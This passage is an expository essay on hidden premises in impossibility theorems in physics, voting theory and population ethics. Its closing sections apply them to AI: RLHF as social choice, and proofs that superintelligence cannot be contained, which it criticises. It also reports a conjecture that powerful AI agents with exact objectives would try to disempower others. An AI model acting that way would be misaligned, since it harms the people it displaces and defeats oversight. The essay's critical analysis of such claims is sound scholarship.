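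Both accounts fit the results for the same thousand electrons. One defines "the sum" as the quantity whose averages always add up, which gives it hidden values of 2, 0 and −2, and a magnet set along the diagonal does not measure it. The other defines "the sum" as whatever that magnet measures, so its values are +√2 and −√2, and additivity fails. The two sides agree that no hidden-variable theory can satisfy both premises, but they disagree about which premise is a definition.

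They also disagree about what would follow from giving up the pair. Von Neumann concluded that "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false". Bub takes this to mean that familiar quantities such as energy and momentum could no longer correspond to operators in the usual way, and in Bohm's theory they don't. But Golub and Lamoreaux, who also defend von Neumann, read him as concluding that quantum mechanics would already have failed in cases where it had succeeded, and they allow that Bohm's theory may be a counterexample to that conclusion. Dieks makes a good case that von Neumann knew his result applied only to theories built on Hilbert space. But von Neumann gave no sign of noticing that dropping additivity for hidden states alone could leave every measurable prediction unchanged.

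His readers often left out the restriction to Hilbert space. In 1963 the physicists Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron wrote that he had proved the "mathematical impossibility" of hidden variables in quantum theory. Louis de Broglie, who had proposed an early version of Bohm's theory in the 1920s, admitted after Bohm's papers appeared that he had overrated the theorem's scope. The simpler story that Bell exposed an obvious blunder has also persisted. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) cites the proof as a valid result that hidden assumptions turned into dogma, and it quotes that story from Dieks, who had described it to dispute it.

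### The Coleman-Mandula theorem

Von Neumann at least wrote his premises down. In the second case, the premise that mattered was not on the list.

A symmetry in physics is a change that leaves the laws unchanged. External symmetries act on space and time, for instance by moving an experiment, turning it or setting it in steady motion. Together they form the Poincaré group. Internal symmetries exchange kinds of particle without affecting space and time. The strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, acts almost equally on protons and neutrons, so exchanging the two is an approximate internal symmetry.

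In the 1960s physicists wanted to combine internal and external symmetries in one larger group. The trivial way is to put them side by side, so that making an internal change and then an external one gives the same result as making them in the opposite order. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, gives two reasons why physicists wanted more than this. In a trivial combination the proton and neutron must have equal masses, but the neutron is slightly heavier, and physicists hoped that a nontrivial combination would explain the difference. They also hoped to unite particles with different spins in one family, as internal symmetries had already done for particles with different charges.

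Attempts to do this in a way that respected relativity kept failing, and some physicists set out to prove it impossible. W. D. McGlinn published a first theorem in 1964, and Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh a more general one in 1965. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula's theorem of 1967 ended most of the work. It concerns symmetries of the S-matrix, the mathematical object that tells physicists how likely a given set of incoming particles is to turn into a given set of outgoing ones. The theorem has five conditions:

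1. The larger group contains the symmetries of space and time in special relativity.
2. All particles have positive energy, and only finitely many types of particle have a mass below any given limit.
3. When two particles bounce off each other, the amplitudes, from which one calculates the probabilities, depend smoothly on the energy and on the momentum they exchange. (The exact requirement, that the amplitudes be analytic functions, is stronger than ordinary smoothness.)
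4. At almost all energies, any two particles affect each other when they meet.
5. One can write the small steps that make up the symmetries as a certain kind of integral over momentum.

Coleman and Mandula called the fifth condition "both technical and ugly" and hoped someone would remove it. If all five conditions hold, the only possible combination is the trivial one.

The theorem also requires the symmetries to form a Lie algebra. Operators called generators describe the very small steps that make up a continuous symmetry such as rotation. In a Lie algebra, two generators A and B combine as AB − BA, which is zero if their order makes no difference, and the result must also belong to the algebra. Lie algebras were the standard way to describe continuous symmetries, and Coleman and Mandula did not list this requirement as a condition.

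A graded Lie algebra has two classes of generators, even and odd. Two odd generators combine as AB + BA, and every other pair combines as AB − BA, as in an ordinary Lie algebra. An ordinary Lie algebra is the special case with no odd generators.

Supersymmetry uses odd generators, which turn a particle into another whose spin differs by half a unit. If Q is such a generator and Q† is its conjugate, then QQ† + Q†Q can generate shifts in space and time. Exchanging particles is therefore no longer independent of moving them. Supersymmetry is a counterexample to the claim that internal and external symmetries can never mix, whether or not it occurs in nature.

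Three groups of physicists arrived at supersymmetry separately. In 1971 Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman, in Moscow, were trying to explain why the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right. In 1972 Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov, in Kharkov, wanted to explain why the neutrino seemed to have no mass. In 1974 Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a two-dimensional result from string theory to four dimensions. According to Dardashti, none of the original papers mentioned Coleman and Mandula, and none of the physicists realised they were using graded Lie algebras, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s. Wess and Zumino mentioned the theorem only in a footnote to their second paper, where they suggested that their symmetries escape it because their algebra is not an ordinary Lie algebra.

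### Dardashti's scheme

Dardashti uses this history to divide any no-go theorem in physics into five elements. One element, the goal, is the target possibility, and the other four are kinds of auxiliary premise.

| Element | Example | What denying it means |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | mixing internal and external symmetries | concluding that the goal is impossible |
| Physical assumptions | any two particles affect each other at almost all energies | rejecting an assumption about nature, or replacing it with a weaker one |
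| Mathematical structure | Lie algebras | looking for a different, often more general, structure |
| Framework | the theory of the S-matrix | asking whether the result holds in another theory, or outside any particular theory |
| Background | measurable quantities have real-number values | giving up well-supported physics that the derivation did not use |

The background example comes from O'Raifeartaigh's theorem. His mathematics left four cases open. One was the trivial combination, and he rejected the other three because they had physically unreasonable consequences. In one of these three, physicists could not always carry out an operation they rely on to guarantee real-number results.

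How much a theorem matters also depends on the exact goal and why people pursue it. Dardashti takes an example from Michael Cuffaro about Bell's most famous theorem, which shows that no theory of a certain local kind can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. The theorem may rule out such a theory as a description of the world, but it does not show that an ordinary computer cannot simulate the same predictions.

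Experiments can count against a physical assumption such as energy conservation, but it makes no sense to say that they show a mathematical structure such as a Lie algebra to be impossible. At most, they show that a particular structure is not enough to describe what physicists observe. Nor can anyone check all the alternatives, because, as Dardashti notes, "all mathematical structures" is not a clearly defined collection. It is therefore especially hard to establish that a representation premise in physics is necessary.

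Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are best understood at first as "go theorems", which show researchers what to try next. This is logically right, because physicists are seldom certain of all the auxiliary premises.

His claim fits the evidence less well as a description of how physicists get past such theorems. The Coleman-Mandula theorem did not lead anyone to supersymmetry. Physicists knew of problems with some of the listed conditions, but Dardashti reports that the list did not prompt them to look for weaker conditions. The inventors of supersymmetry were working on other problems. Bohm studied von Neumann's proof closely, but de Broglie had proposed the basic idea of Bohm's theory before the proof appeared in 1932.

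The earlier symmetry theorems support Dardashti's view better. McGlinn's assumptions looked too strict, so other physicists weakened them. O'Raifeartaigh's version still covered only algebras with finitely many generators, and Coleman and Mandula removed that restriction. Each theorem suggested what to try next, though the result was a more general impossibility theorem. Bell's work on von Neumann's proof followed the same pattern. In all these cases, the researchers were working on a premise they knew about. A list of premises is little help in finding one that is missing from it, which is a good reason for Dardashti's advice to pay more attention to the mathematical structure. He also names several other no-go theorems that physicists later got around, but such a list doesn't show how many have held up.

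### Whose result is it?

Časlav Brukner's 2018 theorem has a premise hidden in its notation. The theorem builds on a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, in which a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory while Wigner, outside, treats the whole laboratory, friend included, as one quantum system. Brukner uses two laboratories, with Charlie and Debbie inside and Alice and Bob outside. Each laboratory receives one of a pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated. Charlie and Debbie measure the spin of their particles along a direction z. Alice then performs one of two measurements on Charlie's whole laboratory, either Z, which in effect checks which result he got, or X, which is incompatible with Z. Bob has the same choice for Debbie's laboratory.

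Brukner assumed that quantum predictions hold at every scale, that a choice on one side does not affect results on the other, that Alice and Bob choose freely, and that the observers' results are objective facts. There are then four numbers, A₁ and A₂ on one side and B₁ and B₂ on the other, each equal to +1 or −1. Consider

A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

One of the brackets on the right is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the average of the expression cannot be more than 2. Quantum theory predicts correlations that break this limit for some entangled pairs. Brukner concluded that the results of Wigner and his friend cannot both be objective facts.

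Okon, in *Reassessing the strength of a class of Wigner's friend no-go theorems*, asks whose result A₁ is. Brukner's conclusion makes sense if A₁ is Charlie's result. The limit of 2 then applies to the results that all four people get in a single run, in which Alice and Bob both perform X measurements. But the quantum prediction that Brukner compares with this limit treats A₁ as the result Alice gets from a Z measurement. The comparison works only if Alice's Z measurement always gives the result that Charlie already got, and likewise for Bob and Debbie. Brukner did not state this premise, and using one symbol for both results makes it easy to miss. If A₁ is Alice's result throughout, the theorem must assume that measurements she never performs have results, and rejecting that assumption would not threaten the objectivity of the results people actually get.

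Bong and colleagues state the premise openly in a later theorem, published in 2020, and this supports Okon's diagnosis. The premise is hard to doubt if, as Bong and colleagues describe it, Alice just opens the door and asks Charlie what he saw. Okon replies that these are different measurements, because Charlie measures a particle and Alice measures a laboratory, and in some hidden-variable theories the result depends on how one measures.

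Okon also denies that quantum theory makes a definite prediction for this experiment, because the textbook theory does not specify what happens when Charlie measures his particle. Theories like Bohm's predict that the limit will fail, while theories in which measurement physically collapses the quantum state predict that it will hold. Brukner could answer that his first assumption rules out collapse. But if measurements have objective results without collapse, the quantum state cannot completely describe the laboratory. Okon argues that a prediction then requires a further theory of whatever the quantum state leaves out, and not every such theory has to predict that the limit will fail.

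## Hidden premises in voting theory and population ethics

When economists and philosophers prove that no satisfactory rule exists for combining people's preferences or for ranking populations, they start from conditions they think a good rule should meet. Readers tend to argue about those conditions, but the proofs also depend on premises about which preferences a rule has to handle, what information it receives and how finely welfare divides into levels. Some of these premises went unnoticed for years.

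### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could turn the preferences of individual people into one ranking for the whole group. The difficulty already appears when three voters rank three options:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Suppose that, of three voters, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting then produces a cycle, so whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have another one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Arrow's innovation was to list the properties a good rule should have and ask whether any rule has them all.

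The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the result in its modern form. There are finitely many voters and at least three options, and the only information the rule receives is how each voter ranks the options, with ties allowed. No rule then meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings.
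- **Social ordering.** The answer is always a complete and transitive ranking. It compares every pair of options (possibly as a tie), and if it puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it puts x at least as high as z.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose every preference for one option over another is also the group's.
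- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks x against y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.

Arrow did not list the second condition. He built it into his definition of a rule.

A standard proof uses Condorcet's three rankings repeatedly. A set of voters is decisive if, for any x and y, the group ranking places x above y whenever everyone in the set does, however the other voters rank them. The whole electorate is decisive by weak Pareto. Take any decisive set with at least two members and divide it into two parts. Give everyone in the first part voter 1's ranking, everyone in the second part voter 2's, and everyone outside the set voter 3's.

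1. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C.
2. The group either ranks A above C or ranks C at least as high as A.
3. If it ranks A above C, the first part has got its way against everyone else, because all the others prefer C to A.
4. If it ranks C at least as high as A, then it ranks B above A, because B is above C. Now the second part has got its way, because only its members prefer B to A.

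By independence, the part that won will win again whenever the voters divide in the same way over that pair. A similar argument shows that it wins on every pair, whatever the other voters think, so it is decisive by itself. Repeating the division leaves a single decisive voter, a dictator.

Step 2 uses completeness and step 4 uses transitivity. The proof also requires that the rule accept Condorcet's combination of rankings and that there be at least three options. With only two, majority voting meets all the conditions. The number of voters matters only at the end, where the dividing has to stop because that number is finite.

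### Blau's correction

Arrow's original theorem was false as he stated it. In 1951 he required only that there be some three options that voters could rank in any way, not that the voting rule accept every combination of rankings. In 1957 the mathematician Julian Blau showed that this requirement is too weak for the theorem to hold when there are more than three options.

A small countermodel shows why. Suppose an odd number of voters may rank A, B and C however they like, but each always puts a fourth option, D, either first or last. The group copies voter 1's ranking of A, B and C, and a majority decides whether D goes first or last. The result is always a complete and transitive ranking that respects unanimous preferences, and the order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Voter 1 decides the order of A, B and C, but he is not a dictator, because the majority can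 overrule him about D.

Arrow originally assumed only that voters could freely rank some set of three options. Later versions of the theorem either require that voters be able to freely rank every set of three, or admit all combinations of rankings. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted Blau's criticism but complained that Blau's revised theorem rested on far stronger assumptions and so seemed to lose much of its practical significance. Wantzel could have added the missing lemmas to his trisection proof without changing his theorem, because they were true, but Arrow had to assume more. He restated his conditions in his second edition in 1963.

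### Giving up one condition at a time

Unrestricted domain is too strong an assumption if voters' preferences are sure to follow some pattern. Suppose three bears are choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa ranks the options hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks them cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks them warm, hot, cold. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Warm porridge beats each alternative by two votes to one. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always yields a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite first. With an even number, ties can spoil the ranking, but adding an imaginary voter with fixed single-peaked preferences repairs it.

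This works only if voters really are like this, and not every pattern of preferences helps. Suppose three selfish people are sharing six slices of pie, and each cares only about getting more. Option A gives them 3, 1 and 2 slices, option B gives 2, 3 and 1, and option C gives 1, 2 and 3. The first person ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B, which is Condorcet's cycle again.

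Weakening transitivity helps less than one might hope. If group preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on the order of the votes. If A first faces B and the winner faces C, C wins, but if B first faces C and the winner faces A, A wins. Sen showed that keeping transitivity for strict preferences and dropping it only for ties is consistent with Arrow's other conditions, but Allan Gibbard showed that every rule of this kind gives power to an oligarchy. The group prefers x to y whenever all the oligarchs do, and each oligarch can veto any group preference.

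Dropping independence allows the Borda count, which gives candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking. With four candidates, first place earns four points, second three, third two and last one. If one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, then B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, B falls to 9 points and A wins, though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. This gives voters a reason to lie about their rankings, an objection Borda is supposed to have answered by saying that he intended his scheme for honest people.

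Independence also excludes information that many people would think relevant. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gives the example of the American presidential election of 2000. The condition excludes voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, from the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush, just as it excludes their opinions of Abraham Lincoln, which had no bearing on whether they preferred Gore to Bush.

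### Adding information

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Arrow excluded this deliberately, because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Sen replaced each voter's ranking with a utility function, which gives every option a number. Suppose the three voters in Condorcet's cycle have these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
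| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 12 |

Adding up the utilities ranks B first, then A, then C. But if nobody can compare one person's units with another's, voter 3's utilities could equally well be written on a scale ten times as large. The totals would then be 70, 69 and 102, and C would come first. A rule that ignores such changes of scale therefore cannot use the totals. Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough to escape the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between people.

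Grades such as "good" and "terrible" carry more information than rankings without measuring how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades, when an odd number of people vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow overlooked this possibility at first but came to see it late in life. The method requires voters to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards might differ in any way, a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

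Arrow's theorem assumes a finite electorate, which is the easiest premise to miss because every real electorate is finite. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Arrow's other conditions are consistent if there are infinitely many voters. Such a rule classifies every set of voters as decisive or non-decisive, so that exactly one of any set and its complement is decisive, any set containing a decisive set is decisive, and the overlap of two decisive sets is decisive. The group prefers x to y when the set of voters who do is decisive. If one decisive set prefers x to y and another prefers y to z, everyone in their overlap prefers x to z. The overlap is decisive, so the group also prefers x to z, and its preferences cannot form a cycle.

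With finitely many voters, the overlaps between decisive groups shrink until one person is decisive, but with infinitely many voters this need not happen. Proving that a suitable sorting of groups into decisive and not decisive exists takes the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians assert that a set exists without constructing it. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann added in 1972 that the resulting voting rule is hardly more democratic than a dictatorship, and said it has an "invisible dictator". If an infinite electorate is divided into a million parts of equal size, exactly one part is decisive.

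### Arrhenius's theorems about populations

Philosophers have proved similar theorems about which populations are better than others, judged by how well the people in them live. The simplest theory ranks populations by their total welfare. If 10 billion people live at level 100, the total is 1 trillion, so the theory ranks them below 2 trillion people at level 1, whose total is 2 trillion. It implies that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, notes that all the impossibility results in the field include a condition that rules this conclusion out, and that some theorists accept it instead.

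Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, has proved six theorems of this kind. According to the first, no ranking of populations meets all three of these conditions:

- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations have the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with the higher welfare is better.
- **Quality.** Some population of people who all have very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, of people with very low positive welfare.
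- **Quantity.** A slight loss of welfare for everyone can be made up by having enough additional people, as long as their lives are still worth living.

Suppose that level 100 is very high, levels 1 to 3 are very low but positive, and adjacent levels differ only slightly. Start with the population at level 100 that the quality condition describes. The quantity condition implies that some larger population at level 99 is at least as good, some still larger one at level 98 is at least as good as that, and so on. After 98 steps, everyone is at level 2. Egalitarian dominance implies that the same number of people at level 3 would be better. So a population at level 3 is better than the original one, which contradicts the quality condition.

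### Enough small steps

The proof assumes that a finite number of slight steps can lead from level 100 to level 2. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, calls this premise Small Steps and describes it as "typically suppressed". He later published the argument as *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018). Carlson (2015) raised much the same objection in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, and had almost finished his draft when he received an unpublished paper by Thomas.

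Their countermodel gives every life a pair of whole numbers. A life with a higher first number is better, and the second number breaks ties, as the second letter does in a dictionary. Thomas imagines that the first number counts love and the second counts money, and that any amount of love is worth more than any amount of money. Excellent lives have a first number of at least 1, and lives barely worth living have a first number of 0 and a positive second number. To compare populations, the model adds up each number separately and applies the same rule to the totals.

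A single life at (1, 0) is then better than a trillion lives at (0, 5), whose total is (0, 5 trillion), so the quality condition holds. The quantity condition also holds. A slight loss that changes only the second number can lower a life from (1, 0) to (1, −1), and three people at (1, −1) have a total of (3, −3), which is better than the total of (2, 0) for two people at (1, 0). Further slight losses of this kind lead to (1, −2), (1, −3) and so on, but never to a pair that begins with 0. Egalitarian dominance holds as well, so all three conditions of the theorem hold together.

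Thomas says that love and money are only an illustration. Infinitely many levels lie between (0, 0) and (1, 0), so (1, 0) can stand for a wonderful life. Thomas is replying to the worry that the example is a trick, since a life with the smallest amount of love seems hardly better than a life with none.

Arrhenius did argue for such a premise. He thought it improbable that differences between lives can get finer without end, and concluded that only finitely many levels lie between any two. Carlson replies that this argument supports at most the claim that each level has a next one above and below it. In the countermodel, the level just above (1, 1) is (1, 2), but infinitely many levels separate (1, 1) from (2, 1). Arrhenius also claimed that even if there is always another level between any two, one can pick out a fine-grained sequence of levels with only finitely many members between any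 two. Carlson shows that this fails for pairs of real numbers in dictionary order.

Carlson also gives a positive reason to doubt the premise. In one sequence of lives, the first contains nothing good except one second of mild pleasure, the second contains two seconds, and so on. Each life is slightly better than the last, but plausibly none is as good as the best life one can imagine, with friendship, knowledge and purposeful work. This view does not require that any single good outweigh all amounts of another. A life may need most of these goods together to be excellent, and adding a missing kind of good may never be a slight change.

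Small Steps also depends on keeping the same standard of "slight" throughout. Thomas suspects that people find the quantity condition plausible because they confuse it with a weaker one, which says that at each level, some sufficiently small loss in welfare can be made up for by a larger number of people. The size of that loss may vary with the level. Welfare could fall from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, and keep losing half its remaining distance from 50. Each loss might be small enough to make up for, but no number of these losses would bring welfare down to 50.

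Arrhenius's sixth theorem also has problems with quantifiers. Thomas discusses one of the conditions involved in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*: a slight loss to one badly off person is worth accepting if enough others gain a great deal. Some of Arrhenius's informal versions let the number of others depend on who else exists (the background population), but the proofs require a single number that works for every background population. The sixth proof also contains a mistake about whether a background population has to be fixed in advance. Thomas corrects the proof, reaching a slightly weaker conclusion that he thinks is not much less repugnant.

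### The price of rejecting Small Steps

Thomas and Carlson both find that the countermodel meets the conditions of Arrhenius's first, fourth, fifth and sixth theorems. It violates inequality aversion, a condition of the second and third. Under this condition, when a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare at some level in between. In the countermodel, one person at (1, 0) and a billion at (0, 1) are better than a billion and one people at (0, 2), and the same is true for any number larger than a billion.

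Carlson doesn't consider giving up inequality aversion a serious loss, because the condition can rank an extra second of mild pleasure for each of a vast number of people above lifting many people into the best lives imaginable. He and Thomas also point out that the name is misleading, since total utilitarianism satisfies the condition even though its rankings depend only on the sum of welfare, not on how it is distributed.

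A more serious problem appears when outcomes are uncertain. Applying the dictionary rule to average totals implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a single life at (1, 0) is better than creating a trillion lives at (0, 5) for certain. Thomas finds this kind of result hard to believe and uses it against a similar view of Parfit's. Avoiding it requires giving up either the dictionary rule or the idea that risky choices should be ranked by their average results.

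Elliott Thornley's *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021) accepts that denying Small Steps, which it calls Finite Fine-Grainedness, allows a ranking that meets the conditions in each of Arrhenius's theorems. But it argues that the impossibility returns for risky prospects whether or not one accepts the premise. The countermodel therefore shows that Arrhenius's proofs need Small Steps, not that population ethics has a satisfactory theory.

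### Uncertain objectives for machines

Some researchers apply these theorems to AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys impossibility theorems in the field and finds that some have implicit assumptions that limit their application. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) uses Arrhenius's theorems to argue that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an exact objective, one that ranks every pair of outcomes. It proposes that the machines should sometimes be uncertain which outcome is better.

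He considered two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, the machine may treat two outcomes as incomparable. Suppose a set of ethical conditions requires each outcome in a cycle to be better than the one before. If the machine leaves only one comparison open, the others settle it by transitivity, in the opposite direction to the one the conditions require. So the machine has to leave at least two comparisons open to avoid contradiction.

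In the second, the machine assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the n comparisons in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each comparison add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. Arrhenius's second theorem has a cycle of four comparisons, so the largest probability is at least 1/4. The proof of the first theorem above uses 98 small losses, one application of egalitarian dominance and one of the quality condition, so the largest probability need only be 1/100. The machine can therefore reject a long chain of small steps while having very little doubt about any one of them.

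Eckersley's proofs show how much uncertainty is needed if one keeps transitivity and doesn't reject any of the ethical conditions outright, but they don't show that rejecting one would be a mistake. One could also avoid the impossibility by rejecting Small Steps. A machine that gives each life a single positive or negative number and adds the numbers up can't do this, because enough copies of any positive number exceed any other number. To reject Small Steps, its designers would have to give each life two numbers and have the machine compare the first before the second.

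Eckersley admits that it is hard to know how a machine should act when it cannot determine which outcome is better. It could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, but none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents with exact, open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain agents would be more tolerant. Neither claim follows from the theorems.

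He is less worried about Arrow's theorem. He says it results from the premise that different people's preferences cannot be compared and from the need to stop voters gaining by lying, and that perhaps neither applies to AI. Sen showed that allowing such comparisons can avoid the impossibility. But honesty is not one of Arrow's conditions, so the theorem holds even if every voter is honest.

### Learning from human feedback

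Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give answers scores that predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Since the people disagree, the scores have to combine their preferences somehow.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule would allow developers to train AI on people's feedback while treating everyone who gives it equally. But this doesn't follow from the theorem. The Borda count and majority voting both treat all voters equally. Arrow proved that no rule meets all of his conditions at once, which leaves open whether one rule is the best of those that don't.

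The paper also uses Sen's theorem that unrestricted domain and weak Pareto conflict with giving each of several people the final say over some choices of their own. It concludes that no more than one person's private ethical preferences can be built into the model. That would follow if each person had a guaranteed right to decide certain comparisons, but in ordinary RLHF nobody has that right, because each person's answers are only part of the data.

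Several of Arrow's premises carry over. There are finitely many people and far more than three possible answers. Giving each answer a single score produces a complete and transitive ranking. Developers do not know beforehand what people will prefer, which was Arrow's reason for assuming an unrestricted domain. But on a narrow question, such as how long an answer should be, preferences may well be single-peaked.

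Independence does not carry over to the usual reward model. In this model, the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the answers' scores and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose everyone compares every pair equally often and always follows their own ranking, and the model can give each answer any score. With the scores that best fit the data, each answer's predicted number of wins then equals its actual number. Answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank answers by total wins, which is the same order the Borda count gives.

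Under these ideal assumptions, the reward model meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence. Its ranking of two answers can therefore depend on what people think of a third, and on which other answers the developers included. Unlike the ideal model, real reward models have to estimate the scores of answers nobody compared, so they may rank an answer below one that everybody likes less.

Training a model to choose an answer instead of scoring answers would not avoid the impossibility. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem covers rules that pick only a winner. It also points to research on combining other kinds of input, including approvals, grades and probabilities. Developers could collect these instead of comparisons, although grades help only if people use them in roughly the same way.

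Arrow's framework also assumes that the rule receives everyone's complete ranking, which nobody training a language model could collect. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) drops this assumption. It treats the data as a sample of person-issue pairs and uses statistical learning theory to study decisions meant to represent the whole population. Sampling adds a source of error unrelated to Arrow's theorem. Even with only two options, where majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions, a majority vote within a small or unrepresentative sample can select the option that most people in the population like less.

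## Undecidability proofs about containing and verifying AI

Arrow's and Arrhenius's theorems appear in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey of impossibility results that bear on AI. The survey sorts several dozen results by the obstacle behind each.

| Class | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Some questions about programs or numbers are beyond any one method of proof or computation | No program can tell which programs will stop |
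| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Behaviour alone does not reveal a person's preferences |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many different rules | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Tradeoffs | No option does best on every goal | Arrow's theorem |
| Intractability | An answer exists, but finding it takes too much time or memory | Some shallow neural networks need exponentially many parts to imitate deep ones |

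A second label records whether a result concerns formal models or systems that learn from data. Newer results fit the scheme too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proves a tradeoff for an AI that gives a defender public advice, which an attacker can also read.

The survey also records how well each result is proved. It marks the claim that nobody can fully explain an AI's decisions as unproved. It accepts Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable, but only "under degenerate conditions". It lists the claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence as proved, without qualification, and places it in the deduction class. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results of this class rule out 100% guarantees of security, but whether they do depends on what the guarantee has to cover.

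### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts up to 100 and then stops is easy to predict. But consider one that tries the odd numbers in turn and stops at the first that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether this program would ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can answer this kind of question correctly in every case. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, has published a short version of the proof, which goes roughly like this:

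1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program and any input, always answers, and is always right about whether the program would stop on that input.
2. Use H to build another program, K. Given the text of a program X, K runs H to find out whether X would stop when given its own text. If H answers yes, K runs forever. If H answers no, K stops.
3. Give K its own text. If H answers that K will stop, K runs forever. If H answers that K will run forever, K stops.
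4. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

K defeats H in the same way that Ismael's box with the two lights defeats a predictor. The proof also assumes that programs can read the text of other programs, that one program can contain another, and that a program can loop. All three assumptions are true in any general programming language, so the result is as firm as the one about trisecting an angle. Extending it from programs to every possible method requires one more premise, the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step method. Brcic and Yampolskiy explicitly assume something similar, that intelligent behaviour is computable.

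Henry Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. Every program computes a partial function, which gives an output for each input on which the program stops and nothing for the rest. Let S be any set of functions that programs can compute. Rice proved that if S contains at least one of these functions and leaves out at least one, no program can correctly determine, for every program P, whether the function P computes is in S. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that Rice's theorem covers only what a program does, not how its text looks. For example, it is easy to check whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

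### First compute, then do harm

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), which they had first posted in 2016. They wanted to know whether a checker could examine any program in advance and say whether running it would harm people. Their proof turns such a checker into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Suppose the checker always answers, and is always right, for every program and input.
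2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T stops, does something harmful. T runs as a bare calculation connected to nothing, so it does no harm while it runs.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I.
4. So the checker's verdict on the new program reveals whether T stops on I. This works for every T and I, which contradicts Turing's result.

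The proof correctly rules out a single checker that handles all programs, always answers and is never wrong. The result is unconditional if these requirements are part of what is claimed to be impossible, as the limit on tools is in the trisection theorem. The shorter claim that superintelligence cannot be contained is about containment by any means, so the proof supports it only with the hidden premise that containment requires a checker meeting all these requirements.

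The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it did in Scriven's proof. For every checker there is a program it gets wrong, but there is no single program that every checker gets wrong. Whether a particular program does harm on a given input has a yes-or-no answer. A checker that always outputs yes and one that always outputs no are both useless, but one of them is right about that program. So no individual AI system is undecidable in this sense, though people may still be unable to find out whether it is safe.

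Alfonseca and colleagues connect their theorem to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. But apart from limits on memory, an ordinary laptop can run any program too, so the same reasoning would imply that nobody can contain a laptop. In practice, an operating system restricts a program without predicting what it will do. When the program tries to delete a file, the operating system checks whether the program has permission.

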